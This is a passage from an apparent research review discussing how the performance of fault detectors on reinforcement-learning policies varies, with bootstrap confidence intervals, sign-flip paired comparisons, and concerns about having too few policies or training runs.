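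Results sometimes differ widely between policies. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC on the lander has a 95% interval from 0.605 to 0.715 across ten policies, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 between policies. Testing only one policy could easily have given an AUROC of 0.57 or 0.75.

Mittag and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole policies with replacement 10,000 times. To compare two detectors, they take the difference between them on each policy, then randomly flip the signs of these differences to test whether they could be due to chance. Both detectors monitor the same policies, so a policy that is hard for both has less effect on the difference.

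Ten policies may still be too few for reliable intervals in a single environment. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarks for reinforcement learning, found that resampled intervals for algorithm performance could require at least 100 training runs per environment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that even 30 runs can be too few when results are heavily skewed. Mean delays are likely to be skewed if one policy's detector misses many faults, since each miss adds hundreds of steps. The averages over all 60 policies are more reliable, but their intervals apply only to these six environments and four faults.
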